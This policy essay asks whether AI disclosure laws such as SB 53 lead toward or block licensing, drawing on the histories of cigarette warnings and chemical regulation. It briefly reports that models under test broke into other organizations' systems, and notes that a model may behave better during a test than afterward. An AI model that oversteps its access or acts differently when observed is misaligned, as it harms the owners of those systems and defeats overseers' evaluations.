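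If these incentives prevail, officials will collect many documents but few comparable results. Opponents of a license can then say that the evidence is still insufficient. Casper and colleagues show how familiar this argument is by printing three unattributed quotations that each call for more evidence before acting. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The resemblance doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong, since people can make the same argument whether or not a danger is real.

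Critics of disclosure can use this evidence, but Casper and colleagues, who want evidence-producing laws first, don't share their conclusion. They think a lack of evidence can justify delaying only "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and not "process" regulation, which governs how developers do it. Their process rules include independent risk assessments and would also let courts compare developers' documents, so that a careless company would look bad beside its competitors.

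They also answer the opposite objection, that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. If it does, they write, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and a democracy should not protect itself from information. Someone who fears that regulation will stop at disclosure can accept this reasoning and still doubt that SB 53 will produce information good enough to persuade anyone.

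### The technology arrives first

Some critics think there is too little time for two rounds of lawmaking. Their objection applies even if disclosure eventually leads to licensing, because a licensing requirement introduced in 2032 would not prevent a catastrophe in 2029. They predict that the first great harm will come from a model whose developer had filed every required document on time.

Some advocates of mandatory audits before release reason this way. They concede that disclosure plus voluntary incentives might have been enough a couple of years ago, when models were weaker. Now they want the government to set a safety standard, an independent auditor to check each model against it, and a regulator to block any model that fails. They think competition stops any one company from holding back a model it suspects is unsafe, and that publishing more information does not change this.

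Supporters of licensing also argue that control can come before evidence. They say regulation of aircraft and medicines began before anyone had a mature science of safety, and companies developed the science because they had to satisfy the regulator. On this view, a license would produce evidence faster than a disclosure duty. Tern would have a strong reason to run better tests if it could not sell its model until the results convinced the regulator. The argument's weak point is that it requires a regulator who can tell a good test from a bad one from the first day.

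*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, skips the disclosure stage and proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Data centers and cloud providers above a certain capacity would need a compute license, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third license, which they would get automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable.

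ControlAI would also ban some abilities, even in models below the thresholds. The banned abilities include surpassing human intelligence in general tasks and improving other AI systems. A developer that broke the rules could lose its license and its model, and face criminal charges.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles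 Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

The pause partly addresses Winter and Bullock's warning that an inexperienced agency would license badly. Under this bill, the agency would hire staff and write its rules while no new models were arriving, so its early mistakes could not let a dangerous model through. But the public would go without any benefits of the delayed models until the agency was ready, and the sponsors' summary of the bill includes no deadline for a slow or underfunded agency.

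The sponsors object in particular to letting a few technology executives "write their own rules", according to a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. That is a fair description of a safety framework under SB 53. Yet their case for the bill rests partly on companies' disclosures. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified it with recent incidents, acknowledged by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which models under test broke into other organizations' systems. The companies did not necessarily disclose these incidents because a law required it, but the information led two lawmakers to propose something far stricter than disclosure.

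In September, the Los Angeles Times judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring still considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

### Cigarette warnings, 1965 to 2009

American cigarette warnings are the critics' best example, because a federal law required disclosure 44 years before an agency gained power over the product.

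The government had ample evidence when it began. By 1962, more than 7,000 publications had covered smoking and health, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). In January 1964, an advisory committee to the Surgeon General concluded that smoking was dangerous enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, responded within months with a rule that would have required every cigarette pack and advertisement to state that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Several states also began to regulate cigarette labels and advertising.

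The rule was due to take effect on January 1, 1965. Congress asked the FTC to wait six months, and in July it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The new warning didn't mention cancer or death. *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, a review of research on such labels, attributes the softer wording to political pressure from the tobacco industry.

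The industry also lobbied successfully for a preemption clause, which barred state and federal bodies from requiring any other health statement on a pack, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labeled cigarettes. The act's declared purposes were to inform the public and to protect commerce from inconsistent rules.

Congress did set the advertising provisions to expire on July 1, 1969. As that date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to ban cigarette commercials, and the California State Senate voted to ban all cigarette advertising. Congress then passed a second act, which banned cigarette advertisements from radio and television and changed the label from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous". The act also allowed the FTC to require warnings in print advertisements after a delay, which the FTC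 did in 1972.

The second act, however, restricted the states much more than the first, which had only banned them from requiring statements. It barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes, and this broader wording later blocked some of the claims that smokers brought against tobacco companies.

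Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in 1983, and she died of lung cancer the next year. The jury found that one of the makers, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn smokers before 1966. But it also found that Cipollone had voluntarily and unreasonably exposed herself to a known danger. It assigned her 80 percent of the responsibility, and her estate received nothing. Her husband was awarded $400,000 for his own losses because Liggett had broken promises made in its advertising.

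The trial court had barred claims about the companies' advertising and promotion after 1965 because of the labeling acts. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the 1965 act had not blocked lawsuits for damages, but that the 1969 act had blocked some of them. A smoker could no longer argue that a company's advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, but she could still sue for broken promises, deliberate fraud or a conspiracy to hide the facts.

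The label therefore partly protected the industry from lawsuits. It may also have helped with juries, since a printed warning makes it easier to argue that a smoker knew the danger. However, the court's summary of the findings in Cipollone's case does not mention the label as a reason. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a commentary on the 2009 tobacco law, counts this courtroom defense among the reasons tobacco companies were the long-run winners of the 1965 compromise.

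In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to go beyond labels. It classified nicotine as a drug, estimated that tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, and issued rules on sales and advertising to protect young people. Tobacco companies sued, and in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the agency this power. The majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because any product it regulated had to be safe for its intended use and it had found that cigarettes were not. But Congress had repeatedly chosen to regulate cigarette labels and advertising, which the majority took to show that it wanted cigarettes to stay on sale. The majority added that the tobacco laws passed since 1965 formed a separate system with no place for the FDA.

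Nine years later, Congress gave the agency explicit authority, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*. The 2009 act included a premarket review of new tobacco products, which is a form of license.

Preemption is the clearest mechanism in this history. The 1965 act stopped states from requiring stronger warnings, the 1969 act stopped them from restricting advertising on health grounds, and in 2000 these laws helped defeat a federal agency. The cigarette industry also shaped a disclosure rule and then used it as a defense. Makers of smokeless tobacco did the same in the 1980s. By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings on their products, and many of the warnings mentioned nicotine and addiction. According to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning that smokeless tobacco is not a safe alternative to cigarettes*, the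 industry responded by negotiating a federal warning that it preferred and that could override the state versions.

The tobacco case gives less support to the idea that lawmakers turn to other issues. Congress passed six tobacco laws between 1965 and 2000, but it focused on labels, advertising and sales to minors and did not let an agency regulate cigarettes themselves.

The tobacco case also does not show that self-written reports yield too little evidence, or that technology changes faster than the law. The warnings gave smokers information that researchers already had, whereas frontier AI laws are meant to give officials information that only developers have. A law requiring tobacco companies to hand over their internal research would be a better comparison on that point. And cigarettes did not become much more capable between the first label and the 2009 act. The delay did damage by letting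 a known harm continue every year, while critics of AI disclosure mostly fear a new one.

### Whether anything stronger was available

Supporters of disclosure can reply that nobody could have passed a licensing requirement for cigarettes in 1965, so the warning label did not displace one.

The premise is well supported. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Brown & Williamson* lists four bills from April 1963 to January 1965 that would have put smoking products under the FDA, and none became law. Anthony Celebrezze, the secretary of health, education and welfare, advised Congress against the idea. He warned that the Surgeon General's findings might force the FDA to outlaw cigarettes, and he did not think Americans would accept a ban after their experience of Prohibition.

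But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the label displaced a stronger rule. The FTC had already issued a rule that covered advertising and named cancer, and Congress replaced it with what the Supreme Court called half of that regulation. Congress also stopped the states from experimenting. It is uncertain how much the FTC or the states would have achieved, since tobacco companies might have defeated the FTC's rule in court and the California ban had passed only one chamber. Even so, the alternative to a weak disclosure law in 1965 was a stronger disclosure law, and perhaps a variety of state controls.

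The reply also applies only to the year the law passed. By 1996 the FDA was willing to regulate cigarettes, and the labeling laws helped the companies stop it. The FDA might have lost even without those laws, because it had denied for decades that it had authority over tobacco and its own statute fitted the product badly. Still, the 1965 law, which displaced no license when it passed, contributed to a 13-year delay in federal control after 1996.

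The reply is stronger for SB 53 than it was for cigarettes. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and the Stanford gap analysis, which supports that bill's audits and restrictions on release, acknowledges that California's political process had rejected them. SB 53 also leaves other states and Congress free to do more. The reply is more doubtful for New York, where both chambers had passed a stricter bill.

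A federal ceiling copied from SB 53 would be the closest match to the 1965 act. The reply fails in that case, because the ceiling would cancel Illinois's audit requirement before any audits began.

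## The case for stopping short of a license

Someone can oppose a license without thinking that frontier AI is safe. Many opponents accept disclosure duties, incident reports and even audits. They object only to the license, because they doubt that officials could judge applications well, or they fear the power to reject one more than they fear the models. If they are right, lawmakers should treat a disclosure law as the end state rather than a step toward licensing, and put their effort into making it work.

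### Whether AI resembles a drug

People who propose a license often point to the FDA, which must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over medicines, examine the comparison. They define approval regulation as the power to make a firm test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the firm may take the next step. The regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

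Medicines suit this system partly because a molecule stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so the FDA knows what it is approving. But a customer could train Tern's model further on new data, or build it into software that lets it take many steps alone, and either change might raise its score on the network test. Officials would have to decide which changes require a new license. They would also find it harder to pool evidence. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because the patients all took the same drug, but reports about a much-modified model may describe different products. A license that covered only release would also miss part of the danger, because a thief could copy an unreleased model, whereas a drug that fails its trials does no harm in storage.

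Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. They know to look for liver damage, and can estimate from a trial how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do this for frontier AI. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may be unable to complete the list. Red teamers, who attack a model to find its flaws, mostly find the failures they thought to look for. Financial stress tests had this weakness before the 2008 crisis, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tern could get a more precise success rate by running its network test five hundred times instead of fifty, but it would learn nothing about dangers it hadn't thought to test for. A model may also behave better during a test than afterward.

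Enforcement is imperfect even for medicines. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run follow-up studies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce oversees AI developers.

Supporters of a license can also use some of this analysis. A veto leads to extra testing, which fits their argument that control can come before evidence. Deep uncertainty also weakens the alternatives, since a developer cannot disclose a danger it hasn't imagined.

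Carpenter and Ezell write that none of the obstacles to licensing they list amounts to "an impossibility result", and they describe conditions under which approval could work. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators or data center operators could probably detect it. Rising costs may leave only a few developers, each large enough to handle close supervision. Researchers may agree on better tests, and officials may learn from lighter rules, such as reporting duties, how to define a model and check a company's claims. American drug law also began without giving regulators the power to refuse new drugs.

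But that process took decades, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst harms from AI might leave no chance to learn from them. Such harms might justify stricter rules from the start. Their paper is a stronger argument for waiting for better conditions than for never requiring a license, so people who want to rule one out permanently need another argument.

### Whether an agency could run a licensing system

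*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares four kinds of rule by whether companies could comply with them, whether an agency could enforce them, and whether compliance would reduce the harm that prompted them. It does not consider what legislatures would pass. It finds serious problems with all four, including disclosure.

| Rule | Technical difficulty | Institutional difficulty | Possible side effect |
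|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to produce the information, such as a forecast of a model's effects | The agency must know what to ask for and check the answers | People ignore notices that are too frequent or too technical |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | The agency may face too many models, and some developers will evade it | Outside researchers may find it harder to evaluate models |
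| Licensing | Officials must set standards without knowing how people will use a model | The agency must review, renew and revoke licenses and catch unlicensed models | Established companies gain an advantage |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors may depend on the companies they audit | High cost, especially for small companies |

A general-purpose model is harder to test than a car because it has no single use to imitate, while a crash test can imitate common accidents. Developers also update their models often, sometimes to fix a danger, and a licensing agency would have to decide which updates needed fresh approval. By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it has begun to explore letting a first approval cover limited later updates. This offers some encouragement, but those devices do narrow jobs. The FDA's median review time for a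 standard drug application was 10.1 months in 2018, and an AI developer might have a newer model ready before a review that long ended.

A license may also target the wrong thing. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia, and they argue that closer supervision of the laboratories that make DNA to order might prevent more harm than restrictions on language models. Their comparison covers only the chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence about later models. Any licensing agency would still have to ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already find and do.

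Disclosure also has a poor record. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. Private developers, who have competitors and trade secrets, may do worse than agencies. That would be a problem for any plan to use their reports to guide a later license.

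Guha and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harmful incidents, along with third-party audits under strict rules against conflicts of interest. They advise against creating one new regulator for all of AI, because at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over it. Illinois has since adopted incident reporting and third-party audits for frontier developers, without requiring a license.

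Supporters of a license can answer that preparation would solve much of this. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the same research, estimates that setting up an agency and its standards would take "months, if not years". Anyone who expects licensing to be needed in 2030 could treat that as a reason to start now. A license limited to a handful of frontier developers would also bring few applications, though Guha and colleagues expect the number to grow as capable models become cheaper to train. Officials could limit the workload by raising the threshold, but that would exempt models they would earlier have considered dangerous enough to license.

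### Concentrated power and lost innovation

Some opponents would reject a license even if a competent agency could run it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would create a more dangerous world than the one it was meant to prevent. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and discussed licensing them.

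Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than a manufacturer can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator that required models to be safe would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service, while a few people inside the companies kept access to the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, those people would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Others would try to steal the models or train their own. Companies would also have a strong incentive to capture the licensing board, because it would decide who could build the technology. Howard would instead regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and let people share models openly so that many experts can look for threats.

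There is evidence for parts of this case. Guha and colleagues cite a project that continuously scans open-source software and has found more than 30,000 problems, which would have been difficult if the software were closed. They also cite an estimate that bringing a new medicine to market costs a median of $1.141 billion, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. But that figure covers research and trials as well as dealing with the regulator, so it doesn't show how much a license adds.

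Supporters of a license can reply that power is concentrating even without one. Howard himself describes how Google's data, chips and customers reinforce one another. A licensing board might be the only body able to say no to the largest companies. Howard also claims that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, but the 2026 break-ins by models still under test weaken that claim. His objection to licensing is stronger for models that developers share openly. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a strict license would probably end the open release of the most capable models, along with the independent research that depends on it.

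Another argument against a license is that it could hold back innovation. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment and for letting lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. President Trump gave a similar reason for withdrawing an ambitious draft order on frontier AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership, according to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation. The order he issued in June 2026 sets up voluntary sharing of models with federal evaluators and provides that it may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Congress could still create a license, and a later president could revoke the order.

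Lost innovation is a good reason not to license harmless models, but not a reason to rule out licensing forever. In the two-period example, a license imposed a burden of 30 per period. Suppose the true figure, counting delayed medical research and products that never appear, is 60. Licensing in both periods would then bring a total loss of 120, much more than the 80 for no license. But if reports showed that the risk was high, a license would still prevent a harm of 200 while imposing a burden of 60. An opponent who rejects a license even then must also believe that it would fail to prevent the harm, that officials could not tell high risk from low, or that the board's power would be worse than the danger.

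### A permanent disclosure duty and a pause for the states

Dean Ball, who wrote the 2024 transparency proposal with Daniel Kokotajlo and later worked in the Trump administration, has drafted a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act, that would make disclosure permanent. *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains the draft.

Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, which sets out how they intend their models to behave, and explain any changes they make for children. The first duty depends on research spending, so it would cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a superintelligent system. The state laws, which use a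 revenue threshold, would probably not cover it.

In return, for three years states could not enact AI-specific laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. The ban would then expire, while the disclosure duties would stay in force. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply, and people harmed by AI could sue under the common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases. Ball thinks detailed government rules on how to reduce frontier risks would probably cause more problems than they solved. He admits it is hard to know what to preempt before the country knows what it wants.

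Supporters of a license reply that lawsuits compensate people after a harm, which is little use against a catastrophe, and that three years is a long pause if AI has grave effects on national security within two, as Bullock thinks possible. The draft has an expiry date, so it is less likely than an ordinary federal ceiling to block stronger state laws forever. But Congress could extend the ban, or widen it as it did with cigarettes in 1969. Ball also doesn't mention audits or licenses in his four areas. He says, however, that states could not make developers change their systems to serve local customers, so a state license might lead to a lawsuit over what the ban covers.

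### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The company's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something weaker. It would require the most capable models to undergo a federal evaluation before release, once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the staff and expertise to conduct it. CAISI could recommend safety measures but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response.

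Suppose CAISI reruns Tern's network test, sees the model succeed three times in fifty instead of once, and recommends stronger filters. Tern could still release the model unchanged on March 1, as long as it published that result and explained its decision. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, Tern could release the model without a result and pay no penalty.

OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Its plan also includes annual audits, periodic technical assessments by organizations that CAISI certifies, and a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier systems. The ban would give developers a commercial reason to wait for CAISI. The plan does not rule out a later license, since OpenAI calls the state laws a foundation rather than an endpoint and wants CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities.

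In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) calls the evaluation closer to advice than to a gate. She accepts the value of not letting one government office stand between a company and its customers. But she points out that disclosure doesn't stop a release that the evaluator has warned against, and that liability can't undo a catastrophe. The deadline rule makes this worse, because the requirement would be weakest whenever CAISI had the most work. She suggests more money for evaluations, or a limited extension when CAISI runs late.

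The plan would produce much better evidence than the state laws, because one federal evaluator could compare Tern with its competitors. It would also be only a short legal step from a license, since Congress would just have to give an existing evaluator the power to refuse. Guha and colleagues distrust the usual categories partly for this reason, noting that a mandatory government review of audits before release can work like a license.

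The main danger for supporters of a license is the preemption that comes with it. OpenAI describes its approach as "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules, then Congress adopts them nationally and overrides state laws on the same risks. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) repeated the idea for the company in July. OpenAI supports preemption only with a comprehensive federal framework in place. Khan fears that Congress will preempt the states first, because that takes only a vote, while developing evaluation methods and training assessors takes years. States would then lose their laws before the federal system worked. Even the choice of evaluator is in dispute. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump's order gives the leading role to the National Security Agency, while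 OpenAI wants CAISI, a civilian body.

### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much progress people should give up for protection against an uncertain catastrophe. But four questions of fact also divide those who want a license later, those who fear that disclosure will block one, and those who want no license.

People who hope to design a license from company reports need disclosure to produce evidence that officials can use. So do most opponents of a license, because they rely on the same reports to inform customers, courts and lawmakers. People who fear a permanent disclosure regime expect vague documents that nobody can compare. Definitions alone can delay a reporting system for years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies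 must report.

A regime might move from disclosure to approval because of accumulated reports, a disaster, or a change in who holds power. Carpenter and Ezell attribute the FDA's veto over new drugs to scientific advances and particular crises, and they find no general tendency for regulation to become stricter. If disasters are the main cause, licensing may arrive with or without an earlier disclosure law, and possibly too late.

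Preemption, fixed definitions and companies' attachment to familiar rules could each make disclosure the final stage of regulation rather than a step toward licensing. Ball's ban on state laws would expire after three years, whereas OpenAI proposes no expiry date for its preemption. Careful drafting could keep licensing possible if such details decide the outcome, but it may not help much if companies defend any rule they have adapted to.

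A disclosure law may weaken support for a license if voters relax once it exists, or strengthen support if they learn from it that the problem is serious. The Reason Foundation suggests that disappointment with disclosure could also strengthen the case for a license. It worries that large developers will file routine summaries every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that if SB 53 yields only paperwork, its failure could push legislators "toward heavier tools".

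## Whether disclosure produced the evidence for control of chemicals

Chemicals are a good test of whether reporting duties yield evidence that officials can use, because American companies have reported on new products since the late 1970s and on their pollution since the late 1980s, under separate federal laws. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still knew little about most chemicals on sale. The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, let anyone compare pollution figures from year to year, though researchers have questioned their accuracy.

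### How the 1976 act worked

The act went beyond disclosure. The EPA could require reports, demand tests, and restrict or ban a substance, so in the terms of the AI debate, the act combined reporting with stop power. But Congress attached conditions to each power that together made the powers hard to use. The fullest account of how these conditions worked is *Chemical Regulation* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

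Chemicals already on the market could stay there. About 62,000 were in commercial use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Nobody had to show that they were safe, and the act set no schedule for examining them.

In 1985, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started producing a new chemical, such as a solvent. The notice had to say what the chemical was, how much the company expected to make, what customers would use it for and how people might come into contact with it. The company had to include any test data it already had, but it didn't have to run any tests. If the EPA took no action within the 90 days, the company could start production. It could later make ten times as much, or sell the chemical for another purpose, without sending a second notice, unless the agency had issued a rule that required one.

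Companies had little reason to test their chemicals. Tests could take more than a year, and some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Once a chemical was on sale, a company also had to report any finding of substantial risk immediately, but it could generally keep reassuring results to itself. The EPA therefore received few results for chemicals that had passed their tests, although its scientists wanted those too.

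The EPA estimated that only about 15 percent of notices contained health or safety test data, and most contained no test data of any kind. Its scientists therefore compared each new molecule with similar ones that had already been tested. This worked well for some properties and badly for others. In a 2001 study by PPG Industries, the EPA's models predicted the toxicity of certain polymers to rainbow trout very accurately, but got their effect on algae growth wrong in about a quarter of cases.

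To get better data, the EPA could issue a rule requiring companies to test a chemical, but it needed some evidence about the chemical first. It had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. It also had to show that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. A testing rule took between 2 and 10 years. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in the act's first 15 years the EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and had assessed 13 of them.

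Restricting a chemical was harder still. The EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable, choose the least burdensome remedy that would deal with it, and support the rule with substantial evidence. The 2005 GAO figures show how differently old and new chemicals fared:

| | Chemicals on sale by 1979 | New chemicals, 1979 to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 62,000 | About 32,000 submitted for review |
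| If the EPA did nothing | They stayed on sale | Production could begin after 90 days |
| Test data | Testing required for fewer than 200 | Health or safety data in about 15 percent of notices |
| Controls | Five substances or groups restricted | Some action on more than 3,500 |

The EPA acted on about one in nine new chemicals. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 notices, sometimes after officials told them that controls were coming. For more than 1,200 other chemicals, the agency ordered workplace precautions or tests once production reached a certain level, and for about 570 it required a new notice before any significant new use. The agency had as little data on new chemicals as on older ones, but it could act on the new ones because the law gave officials 90 days to object before production started and let them restrict a new chemical for lack of information. The state AI laws have no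 such waiting period.

Much of what companies did report never reached anyone outside the federal government. About 95 percent of notices included information the company claimed as confidential, which the EPA generally couldn't share with state regulators or foreign governments. The agency had the staff to challenge only about 14 claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged, though officials had picked those that looked most doubtful. When Illinois regulators got access to some of the confidential data for a study, they found toxicity information useful for emergency planning and identified companies that might have broken state reporting rules.

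In 1998, when the act had been in force for more than two decades, the EPA checked what the public could find out about 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It looked for six basic kinds of information that governments had agreed were necessary for a first assessment. All six were available for 7 percent of the chemicals, and none for 43 percent. The agency then asked companies to supply the missing data voluntarily. Many agreed, but by 2005 no company was willing to do so for about 300 high-volume chemicals.

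### The asbestos ban

Asbestos was a different test of the act because officials already knew a great deal about the danger. The EPA opened its case in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. The agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and in 1989 it issued a rule to ban almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

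Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back to the agency. The court accepted that asbestos is toxic but objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation under the act. The agency hadn't calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. The agency had to consider each option in turn, starting with the mildest, and could impose a ban only if no milder option was adequate.

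They also criticized the EPA for counting lives saved over only 13 years, although a young worker would remain at risk for decades. By the agency's own figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA had declined to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens. For some products, it had estimated exposure with a method it announced only after the public hearings had closed.

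A more careful agency could have avoided some of these mistakes, and the court left the EPA free to try again. Rothschild (2024) writes that after this defeat the EPA never again tried to use its original powers under the act to ban a chemical, so people long regarded the act as a dead letter. In 2009, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* noted that the European Union and a number of other countries had largely banned asbestos.

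Most of the evidence against asbestos had come from medical researchers rather than company notices, so the case is a poor test of whether notices work. But it shows that an agency can have ample evidence of harm and still be unable to act on it. Anyone who wants to use AI disclosures to design a later license therefore has to consider the standard of proof in the licensing law as well as the reports the disclosure law requires.

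### The 2016 reform

GAO told Congress in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that changes to the law could make it more effective. Congress made major changes 22 years later, in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that the reform dropped the requirement to choose the least burdensome remedy. The reform also required the EPA to disregard costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

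The reform reversed the default for new chemicals. According to GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), the EPA must now make a formal determination about the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. This requirement is close to licensing, so supporters of starting with transparency duties could count it as a success, since a system of notices eventually became a system of approval.

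But the reform took 40 years, and the notices seem to have helped bring it about mainly because they were inadequate. GAO argued that the EPA needed stronger powers because it knew too little about chemicals, not because company reports had revealed which ones were dangerous. The Reason Foundation fears that SB 53 will lead to stricter rules in the same way. The people who wrote the reform disagree about what it was meant to do. Dimitrios Karakitsos, the lead Senate staff member on chemicals during the negotiations, told a House subcommittee in January 2026 that Congress had not meant to change the review of new chemicals at all, according to Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026).

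### The system in 2026

The approval system is slow. GAO found in 2023 that the EPA typically finished its reviews within the 90-day legal limit less than 10 percent of the time. The National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports a backlog of 571 submissions as of June 1, 2026, slightly fewer than in January. In roughly the first half of the year, the EPA found only 13 new chemicals or organisms unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. In every other review it completed, it found that the substance might present such a risk, which requires the agency to issue an order controlling the substance.

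At the January hearing, a manager from the ingredients company dsm-firmenich said the number of notices had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025. He blamed the reviews for driving innovation abroad, though the figures alone can't show how many useful chemicals companies gave up. By contrast, Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, complained that the EPA had approved the overwhelming majority of new chemicals since 2016 and had allowed more than 600 PFAS, persistent compounds known as "forever chemicals", under an exemption for small volumes. Both may be right, because an agency short of staff can take years to decide and still approve chemicals it has not examined well.

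The EPA's staffing and funding are both uncertain. Michal Freedhoff, who ran its chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee in March that about a quarter of the agency's employees had left within a year (National Law Review, *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, 2026). The agency also relies on fees from chemical companies, and in September Congress extended its authority to collect them only until December 11. In *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, written after the midterms, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but would probably not make broader changes. Republican drafts in both chambers would loosen the review of new chemicals, which could weaken a system that became stricter in 2016.

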